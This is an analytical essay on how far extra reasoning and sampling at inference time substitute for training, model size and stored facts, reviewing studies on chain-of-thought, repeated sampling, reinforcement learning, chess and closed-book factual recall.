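In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that language models solve many more maths problems if they write out their working first. They gave Google's PaLM model eight sample problems to imitate. PaLM solved 18% of a set of school word problems when the samples included only the answers, and 57% when they also included the steps. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the gain didn't come from new parametric knowledge.

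OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. According to the company's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a competition for strong American school students, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's performance improved when it spent more time reasoning.

The gains from longer reasoning varied by task. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues) compared nine models on eight tasks. On logic puzzles, which contain all the information needed to solve them, o1 scored 89% and GPT-4o 13%. On graduate-level science questions, which also require a lot of factual knowledge, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o 48%. All the reasoning models did worse on the chemistry and biology questions, although they wrote more on them.

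### Sampling many answers

A model can also use more computation by answering the same question many times. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 500 answers, coverage is 99% when *p* = 0.01 but only 5% when *p* = 0.0001. A perfect checker will find a correct answer if there is one.

Better knowledge reduces the amount of search needed. When the chance *p* that a single sample is correct is small, a 90% chance of getting at least one correct answer takes about 2.3/*p* samples, so training that makes the correct answer ten times as likely cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of ten.

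In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample kept rising as they increased the number of samples over four orders of magnitude. On a set of real software problems, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one sample and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt.

After 250 samples, 44% of the problems remained unsolved, which suggests that the model's chance of solving most of those was about 1% or less per sample. If the chance had been 15.9% on every problem, 20 samples would have solved 97% of them. Repeated sampling works well on problems the model already solves sometimes, but we can't tell from the average success rate how many such problems there are.

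### When a small model beats a larger one

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether extra computation could make up for a smaller model on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. A model with 14 times as many parameters takes 14 times as much computation to train on the same data and to run for each token. The researchers let the smaller model use all the saved computation to produce its answers.

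How much that buys depends on how heavily people will use the model. Let *M* be the ratio of the models' sizes, and *R* the number of tokens the larger model will generate in use for every token in its training data. Training costs about three times as much per token as generating, so for the same total cost the small model can generate

*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*

times as many tokens.

| Tokens generated in use per training token (*R*) | Tokens the small model can generate for each token from the larger one |
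|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

The small model either revised its answers repeatedly or made many attempts, with a trained checker scoring the individual steps. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 tries. On the easier levels, the small model generally beat the larger one, at least when *R* was low. On the two hardest levels, the larger model usually won, and on the most difficult problems extra computation hardly helped.

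The coverage formula explains most of this. The hardest problems are by definition those on which the small model's *p* is close to zero, so it rarely produces a correct answer even with 258 times as many tokens. The larger model's extra knowledge raises *p*.

The comparison favoured the small model in one respect, because the larger one answered only once, with no extra computation. The researchers also did not count the computation used to assess each problem's difficulty. They chose mathematics because they expected extra computation to help most when models "already have all the basic 'knowledge' needed", so their result shows how well search can replace model size in a domain where search should work best.

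### Trading training for thinking

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimated this trade-off for several methods in 2023. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their figures. As a rule of thumb, each method can cut training computation by about a factor of ten if the computation used to run the model increases by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Jones's result for Hex, in which a tenfold cut in training required about fifteen times as much search, fits this rule.

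How much training compute repeated sampling can replace depends heavily on how much compute it takes to check the answers. When checking takes little compute, sampling can replace up to a thousandfold increase in training compute, but running the model then takes a million times as much compute. When checking takes a lot of compute, sampling can replace only a tenfold increase in training compute, and running the model takes about 28 times as much.

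The trade-off between training a model and running it affects how a company should divide its computation. Suppose a company uses 1 unit for training and 100 for running the model, and a tenfold increase in one makes up for a tenfold cut in the other. It can then use 10 units for each and get the same performance with 20 units instead of 101.

More recent data on reasoning models roughly agree. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared the best models at different levels of training computation on a graduate science test. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while those trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. The increase in inference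 computation is probably smaller still, since a smaller model uses less per token.

Scores also levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, though newer models could usually use more tokens before that happened. The gain from each extra token depended on both the model and the task. Of two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger, trained with nine times as much computation, gained about five times as much per extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller gained more on a test of customer-service tasks.

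Forcing a model to keep thinking can make it less accurate. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* reports that accuracy rose and then fell when researchers extended a model's reasoning with prompts such as "Wait". Using the same budget for separate attempts and taking the most common answer was up to 20% more accurate.

### Five cheap models against a stronger one

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (October 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues introduced SELF-POT, a test of how much extra computation helps in different kinds of work. They gave five cheap reasoning models up to two or four times the budget for a single answer and compared them with Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Opus 5.5 answering once.

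With double the budget, a model gave two answers and kept one by a simple rule. In programming, it kept the program that passed more of the problem's example tests. With four times the budget, it gave three answers and then judged which was best. In the two kinds of agent task, using apps and working in a computer terminal, the models couldn't undo their actions, so they drafted several plans and carried out one.

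The best cheap model in every domain was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Domain | Opus 5.5, one answer | Flash, one answer | Flash, best result with extra budget | Average change for the cheap models, double budget | Average change, four times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 95% | 77% | 87% | +0.7 points | +4.0 points |
| Programming | 93% | 99% | 99% | +6.2 points | −8.6 points |
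| Tasks in apps | 93% | 49% | 51% | −4.2 points | −4.6 points |
| Tasks in a terminal | 43% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In mathematics, extra computation closed a little over half of the gap between Flash and Opus. Flash was still less accurate, and at DeepSeek's peak prices it also cost more than Opus ($0.176 per problem against $0.103). In programming, Flash was not behind Opus to begin with, and Opus's score rises from 93% to 99% when its programs have access to a missing software library.

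The agent results are harder to interpret. MiniMax M2.5 failed to complete a required stage in 159 of 160 app tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B failed in 117. Their scores mostly reflect trouble with the procedure, so we can't judge from them whether comparing plans would help a model that managed to compare them.

Most of the 8.6-point fall in programming has a simpler cause than harm from more search. Yang and colleagues kept the three programs each model wrote for each of the 100 problems and tried other ways of choosing among them.

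| Rule for choosing a program | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One answer, no choice | 419 |
| The model judges three programs | 376 |
| The model judges, with the first program as a fallback | 437 |
| Most example tests passed | 453 |
| At least one of the three is correct | 457 |

The judge often ran out of budget or failed to name any program, and an empty submission counted as wrong. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the judge's total from 376 correct answers to 437, which cut the lead of the tests, at 453, from 77 to 16. The tests also took less computation, since the model didn't have to read its programs again.

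Choosing well among three attempts raised GLM-5, the weakest of the five models at programming, from 66 correct programs to 87. That is a large gain, but Flash got 99 right in a single attempt and at a much lower price. Differences in what the models had learned mattered more here than a few extra attempts. SELF-POT doesn't test hundreds of attempts, but a single answer in mathematics or programming could run to 131,072 tokens, which already allowed a lot of search.

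### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model gives several answers to each problem, a checker marks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. AlphaGo Zero also learned from its own search and went from random play to a superhuman level. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can give a language model new abilities in the same way or only makes it more likely to produce answers it could already find.

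*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning with the base models they started from. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

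Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved from a set of school maths questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that RLVR makes search more efficient without adding new ways of reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

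*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same crossover on 500 competition problems but explains it differently.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After standard RLVR | After RLVR that concentrates on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 86.3% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% | 89.4% |
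| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |

During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, *p* is probably near 1/8, and coverage after 256 attempts is almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise its coverage, but it makes the model favour a narrower set of solutions, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during standard training, while a larger number became unsolvable. When they concentrated training on problems with few or no successes, the loss disappeared. They tested only models of about 7 billion parameters and one set of training problems.

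Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, point out that making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can amount to a new ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the problem 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, it will succeed 16.8% of the time. The researchers trained models on single steps in unfamiliar algebraic systems, and the success rate on longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps.

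By the coverage formula, the base model in this example would need about 70 times as many samples to match the trained model. It could still solve the problem, but it would typically need hundreds of attempts. A small improvement in each step saves more samples on longer problems.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested reinforcement learning on puzzles in an invented programming language, none of which the base model solved in 128 attempts. Ordinary RLVR failed because the model produced no correct answers to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 training steps, and then its success rate rose quickly to nearly 100%. However, it did poorly on new problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

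In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) created all of their model's training data, so they could see what it had learned. The task was to reduce a string of letters to a single letter using fixed rules, within a limit of 256 tokens. At first, the model could not solve problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, because solutions that used one rule at a time were too long to fit. During RLVR it learned to combine several rules into one step, much as Newell's Soar did, and then solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts.

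Studies of what happens inside the networks don't settle the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which outputs a model favours but not how it represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that were inactive early in training and active by the end.

Much of the dispute depends on how many failed attempts it takes to call a model "unable" to solve a problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution. A more useful measure is how many samples the training replaces, which ranges from a handful to more than anyone could practically generate. RLVR can clearly train a model to solve in a few attempts what used to take many, provided that some attempts earn a reward. But a checker that only marks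 answers right or wrong provides little information about the world. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), reports that reasoning learned this way helps much less with general questions than with problems that have checkable answers.

### Language models at the chessboard

In chess, researchers can vary how familiar a problem is without changing the rules. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave language models three sets of 500 positions. One set contained openings that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, another contained positions reached after 20 plies of random moves, and the third contained positions with the pieces on random squares.

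The researchers measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with minimal and with moderate reasoning. Some of the average losses below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Positions | Loss, minimal reasoning | Loss, moderate reasoning | Tokens used | Relative reduction per 1,000 tokens | Absolute reduction per 1,000 tokens |
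|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known openings | 51 | 12 | 3,426 | 22.5% | 12 |
| After random moves | 493 | 72 | 11,800 | 7.2% | 36 |
| Pieces on random squares | 846 | 299 | 16,953 | 3.8% | 32 |

Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that the reduction in loss per 1,000 tokens falls from 22.5% to 3.8%, and suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised. But this measure is the total percentage reduction divided by the number of tokens. A loss can't fall by more than 100%, so with 16,953 tokens even perfect play would score only 5.9% per 1,000. Part of the decline therefore results from how the measure is calculated.

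In absolute terms, each token helped about three times as much in the unfamiliar positions as in the openings, but GPT-5 already played the openings well and had little room to improve there. The difference therefore doesn't show that reasoning works better in unfamiliar positions.

The results show that reasoning did not make up for unfamiliarity. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 played the openings like a strong human player, but on random boards it lost the equivalent of about three pawns per move. Random boards may also be harder in themselves. The average loss of the chess program Leela varied with the kind of position too, from 4 to 54.

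Illegal moves are better evidence, since the rules are the same in every position. On random boards, all the GPT models without substantial reasoning proposed illegal moves at least 70% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, did so 52% of the time on random boards but only 0.2% of the time in the openings. Looking further ahead helps little if a model loses track of the board.

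Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on 100 new positions, each with one best move. When it launched in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40%. Two of five human players got 15 out of 20 right, and one of them took about two minutes per puzzle. Twenty puzzles give only a rough idea of a player's level, and the model scores are now a year old. Epoch AI released a revised version in October 2026 that lets a model write up to a million tokens per puzzle. Chess programs solved puzzles like these long ago using exact rules and a good way to evaluate positions, so the difficulty for language models can't come from the domain being open.

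### The mathematics results of 2026

When a proof checker can recognise a correct solution, a developer can run as much search as its computing budget allows. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The total was about 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent.

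Such an effort suggests that search contributed a great deal, but we can't work out how much from the total. If the agents had worked separately and only one had succeeded, each agent's chance of success would have been around 1 in 10,000, and a single agent would almost certainly have failed. If they shared their results, the coverage formula doesn't apply, because whatever one agent proved became knowledge for the others.

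Knowing which method to try may also have saved a lot of search. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. How much of the result we should credit to search depends partly on where the idea came from.

OpenAI's October manuscripts seem to suggest the opposite. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that the company posted 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made progress on about 9% of them without thousands of agents working on each one.

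This suggests that the model had learned a great deal of mathematics and was good at picking promising approaches. But it may also have done a lot of search, since a single prompt can set off a very long chain of thought. And even with a 9% success rate, 50 attempts at each problem could leave many unsolved. As with the software problems that Brown and colleagues studied, the average may combine some problems the model solves easily with many on which it has almost no chance.

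To separate the contributions of knowledge and search, researchers would need to test the same model on the same problems with different thinking budgets, then repeat the test with a less knowledgeable model. In chess, Thompson varied the search budget of the program Belle, and Berliner's group varied the knowledge available to Hitech.

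## Whether longer thinking makes up for missing facts

Researchers have varied how long models think about factual questions, and have compared models that know different amounts. The questions are closed-book, so a model can use only the knowledge stored in its parameters.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of questions, giving them more and more time to think. SimpleQA asks for single facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. FACTS Parametric uses questions that resemble ordinary web queries. FRAMES often asks questions that require several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

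Most of the models became no more accurate when they thought longer. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as much at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES from low to medium effort but none from medium to high, although it wrote more than twice as much. Google's two Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the smaller budget often cut them off before they had finished. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens didn't help.

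Many models also gave more wrong answers when they thought longer, even though Zhao and colleagues had told most of them to answer only if they were sure. Between the lowest and highest effort, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers, 95% were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers when it thought longer, but in 93% of the cases where it stopped giving a wrong answer, it said it didn't know. In gpt-oss-20b and Grok-3 mini, extra thinking mostly changed whether they answered rather than whether they knew the answer.

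The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests how this happens. In one case it began with the guess that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended by giving 2005 with fair confidence, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues see this as confirmation bias. They add that on SimpleQA the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort, and only 17% of the way through at high effort. Because the reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, the wrong answer still appeared later, after about three times as many tokens. Most of the extra text went back over an answer the model had already produced.

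Sampling 15 answers instead of one and taking the most common left accuracy about the same for most models. Wrong answers became rarer, mostly because "I don't know" was more often the most common answer.

### The information limit

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what extra thinking can achieve. Let *A* be the correct answer, *M* the trained model, *T* everything the model writes, and *R* its final answer. The text can reflect the truth only through what training has stored in the model, and the final answer depends only on the question and the text. It follows that

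*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*),

where *I* is the amount of information, in bits, that one thing gives about another once we know the question. The final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the model had before it started to think. The limit applies equally to one long chain of thought and to thousands of separate attempts.

If a question has *m* equally likely answers, a result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate:

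error rate ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; *M*) + 1) / log₂ *m*.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely answers and the model has 1 bit of information about which is right. Identifying the answer takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), so the model will be wrong at least about 80% of the time, however long it thinks. It may well do worse. If the one bit rules out half of the answers, the model has a 1 in 500 chance of guessing correctly. If there is instead a 1 in 10 chance that the model has learned the exact answer, which also averages about 1 bit, it will be right about 10% of the time.

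The theorem is sound but narrower than it may seem. Zhao and colleagues apply it to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from anything else. The statement of a mathematics problem, however, already determines the answer, so the model only has to compute it. The theorem therefore puts no useful limit on the proofs that reasoning models find.

The theorem also does not establish how much of its stored information a model uses when it answers quickly. Longer thinking can recover only what a quick answer leaves unused, which could be half of that information or none of it.

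### Turning thinking on

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often leave stored facts unused when they answer quickly. The study used three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so the knowledge stored in their parameters is the same in both modes. Each model answered 2,000 questions up to 100 times in each mode. Half of the questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and half from a set built on simple templates.

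Coverage, the chance that at least one of the attempts is correct, was higher with reasoning on for every model and both question sets. Turning reasoning on nearly doubled coverage for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified when the model made many attempts. About 90% of the questions in that set take only one step, so the model had little to deduce. The more complex questions didn't benefit more than the simple ones, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

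Coverage makes a model that guesses widely look better than it is, because a hundred attempts to name the year of an event will include many different years, and one may be right by luck. But the accuracy of single answers also rose.

Gekhman and colleagues compare thinking with not thinking, while Zhao and colleagues mainly compare shorter with longer thinking, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues also tested six models with thinking off, or at the minimal setting for GPT-5, and they too found gains from thinking. The table gives percentages of all questions, before and after switching thinking on at a low setting.

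| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | FRAMES, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 14.6 → 64.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 22.0 → 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 16.9 → 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 50.4 → 52.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 8.6 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 8.3 → 17.0 |

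GPT-5 doubled its correct answers on SimpleQA and made fewer mistakes with an average of fewer than 500 tokens of thinking. It had evidently stored facts that it couldn't produce immediately. Increasing the thinking tenfold from there did not change its overall score, which combines accuracy with caution.

Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain on SimpleQA may come from attempting more questions. With thinking off, it attempted 42% of the questions and got 30% of those right. With thinking on, it attempted 71% and got 32% of those right. The two small Qwen models gained nothing on SimpleQA, perhaps because they had stored so few of the answers.

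### Stored facts and missing facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested which facts models have stored by giving them the passage of a Wikipedia article that leads up to a fact and asking them to complete it. If a model got it right more than half the time without thinking, they counted the fact as stored. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model might have to say where Oasis played its first gig and which famous band played its first gig at that club.

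Calderon and Yona (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*. In a summary of the work, they report that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking. With thinking, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't otherwise recall, and only 5% to 15% of the facts they hadn't stored.

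This is the clearest evidence that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored and rarely makes up for missing ones. The exact percentages depend on the definitions. Some passages may contain enough clues for a model to infer a fact it never stored, which would make the stored share too high. A model that fails to complete a passage may also still have stored the fact, which could account for part of the 5% to 15%.

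The leading models were only slightly less likely to have stored rare facts than popular ones, but the gap in recall between the two often exceeded 25 points. Thinking narrowed that gap. However, a fact in a Wikipedia article is not very obscure compared with, say, one in a company's internal records, so we can't conclude that leading models have stored nearly everything a worker would need to know.

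### How thinking brings a fact back

Gekhman and colleagues investigated why thinking helps with questions that need no deduction. One possible reason is that the extra text lets the model do more computation, whatever the text contains. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a model that writes 500 tokens before it answers can do much more than one that answers immediately.

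To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with the filler. Some of the gain might have come from the model working better with reasoning on, the mode it had practised most, so they also tried a single "Let me think." in that mode. The long filler did better, so the amount of computation matters.

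Performance on SimpleQA-Verified improved with filler up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined up to 16,384 tokens, the longest filler tested. No amount of filler fully matched real reasoning, but it came fairly close for single answers. Ordinary reasoning reached 27.9% accuracy in another of the paper's experiments. If the figures are comparable, meaningless text provided about three-quarters of the benefit of reasoning on a first attempt.

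The content of the reasoning also helps, because recalling one fact makes related facts easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. Gemini 2.5 Flash misnamed the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, but got the name right with reasoning on, after listing the kings in order. The researchers then removed the statement that gave away the answer and showed the rest of the list to the model with reasoning off, and it answered correctly. When they showed it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

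They repeated this for both sets of questions. Lists of recalled facts raised coverage well above the level reached with filler of equal length. On the template questions, a short list of facts worked as well as the full reasoning and took much less compute. A language model removed the answers from the lists, so a few may have remained, but the effect seems too large and consistent for that to explain all of it.

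Priming can also mislead, because the model may invent the facts it primes itself with. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web access to check the individual facts in up to 100 chains of reasoning per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains with no false facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one. On the template questions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

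Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains within each question. They plotted the success rate of the chains with false facts against that of the clean chains and fitted a line, which had a slope of about 0.85. A line through the origin with a slope of 1 would mean that false facts made no difference. But chance alone can push the slope below 1, because some of the success rates come from as few as ten chains, and a question whose clean chains did well by luck will tend to do worse in its other chains. Invented facts plausibly do harm, and the gpt-oss-20b example shows how they can, but the effect is probably much smaller than the raw gap between 71% and 32%.

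Choosing only reasoning chains whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%, but the researchers had to look up the facts to find those chains.

### What a larger model knows

Thinking longer soon stops helping a model recall more facts, but making the model larger continues to help. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, measured this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from easy ones such as the capital of Norway to hard ones such as the research of computer scientists with only a few dozen citations. Li chose facts that a model has to store because it can't work them out.

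Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 15.9 percentage points of accuracy. Size alone explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token, as we would expect if facts are spread over the whole network.

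Li also compared 30 models with and without thinking and found that thinking added 2.3 points on average. It helped most on moderately obscure facts and made no difference on the most obscure, which fits the idea that thinking only helps a model recall facts it has already learned. OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which think for longer, scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary versions in three of four cases.

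Li doesn't calculate an exchange rate, but these figures imply one. If multiplying the parameters by *x* adds 15.9 × log₁₀ *x* points, then a gain of *g* points is worth

*x* = 10^(*g*/15.9)

times the parameters. A gain of 2 points gives 10^(2/15.9), or about 1.3, and the more exact 2.3 points gives 1.4. Switching thinking on therefore adds about as much factual recall as making the model 30% to 40% larger. If the amount of training data grows in step with the model, a model 1.4 times as large takes about twice as much computation to train.

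| Effect of thinking on accuracy | Equivalent change in parameters |
|---|---|
| −11.0 points (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the largest loss) | 0.2 times |
| +2.3 points (average of 30 models) | 1.4 times |
| +17.3 points (DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest gain) | 12 times |

The average gain is uncertain because the gain varies so much between models. A range of 28 points among 30 models suggests a standard deviation of about 7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average would then run from about 0 to 5 points, so thinking could help anywhere from not at all to as much as doubling the parameters. Part of the spread has little to do with memory, because Li scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, and a model that becomes more cautious when it thinks will therefore seem to know less.

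The 15.9 points also depend on the choice of questions. Li used models of increasing size to sort the questions into levels, which spreads the difficulty fairly evenly over the range of sizes and helps produce a straight line. On the fourth level alone, a tenfold increase in size would add about 30 points, and on the seventh alone, about 2. The exchange rate is probably less sensitive to the choice of questions, since thinking also helps most on the middle levels.

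Even allowing for large errors in the estimates, longer thinking compensates for missing facts far less than search compensates for limited training in games. In Hex, about fifteen times as much search could replace a tenfold increase in training, and this substitution could be repeated. For facts, thinking would have to add about 16 points to replace a tenfold increase in parameters, and only one of the 30 models gained that much. There is also little evidence that a second or third increase in thinking would help further. Newell's curve, which shows how much deliberation can replace preparation, becomes nearly flat after a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

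### Whether newer models store facts more efficiently

On many tests, a small new model matches a much larger old one, but Li found no such progress on obscure facts. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). It would have risen by 1.29 points a month if models had improved as fast on these facts as they reportedly have on reasoning tests.

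There could still be a modest gain that the data were unable to detect. The upper end of the interval is about 4 points a year, equivalent to having around 1.8 times as many parameters. A gain of that size would matter over several years, but it is far below the tenfold yearly gain that the reasoning tests imply.

Li produced the first version of the paper in about four days with an AI coding agent, and it contained serious errors. *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the scoring differed from the description in Li's paper. Correcting both problems cut Li's estimate of GPT-5.5's size from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li then revised the scoring and removed faulty questions, and now gives a range for each closed model's size, from about a third of the estimate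 to about three times it.

The trend over time stayed flat in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made, but the effect of thinking was less stable. In their corrected version, thinking was equivalent to multiplying the parameter count by 1.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 3.9 for Grok-4.20. Both figures fall within the spread in Li's revised data, and the gap between them is a reason not to apply the average of 1.4 to any particular model.

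Another study reached similar conclusions about size with a different task. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and then checked whether the references existed and were relevant. For 16 models whose size they knew, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19),

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation. It implies that a topic with ten times as many publications needs only about half as many parameters for the same quality, since 10^(0.46/1.48) is about 2.

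DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with 1.2 million publications. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 publications. A model with a high average score can therefore still have very poor recall on specialised topics.

Thinking had no consistent benefit in this study. It raised the quality of Qwen3-8B's references from 0.05 to 0.11, but lowered Qwen3-14B's from 0.23 to 0.17 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.29 to 0.21. Three models from one family are too few to establish whether thinking helps, and Smith and colleagues left the thinking versions out of their main analysis. The task also didn't let the models say that they knew fewer than ten references, so longer reasoning may have given them more opportunity to make some up.

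### What a model can work out from the facts it has

A model can work out some answers it hasn't stored by combining facts it has. To name the Pink Floyd album released the year Picasso died, it can recall that he died in 1973 and that *The Dark Side of the Moon* came out that year, even if no text in its training data connects the two. A thousand stored facts form nearly half a million pairs, and although most pairs imply nothing new, some imply things that nobody has written down.

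Thinking roughly doubled both small Qwen models' scores on FRAMES, but neither gained anything on the single facts of SimpleQA. GPT-5's score rose by 50 points on FRAMES, compared with 21 on SimpleQA. The FRAMES gain was partly because GPT-5 attempted more questions, 80% with thinking compared with only 25% at its minimal setting. But its accuracy on attempted questions also rose, from 58% to 81%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2 points on FRAMES, from a much higher starting point. With thinking off, it may have worked through the steps in its ordinary reply, which the instructions allowed.

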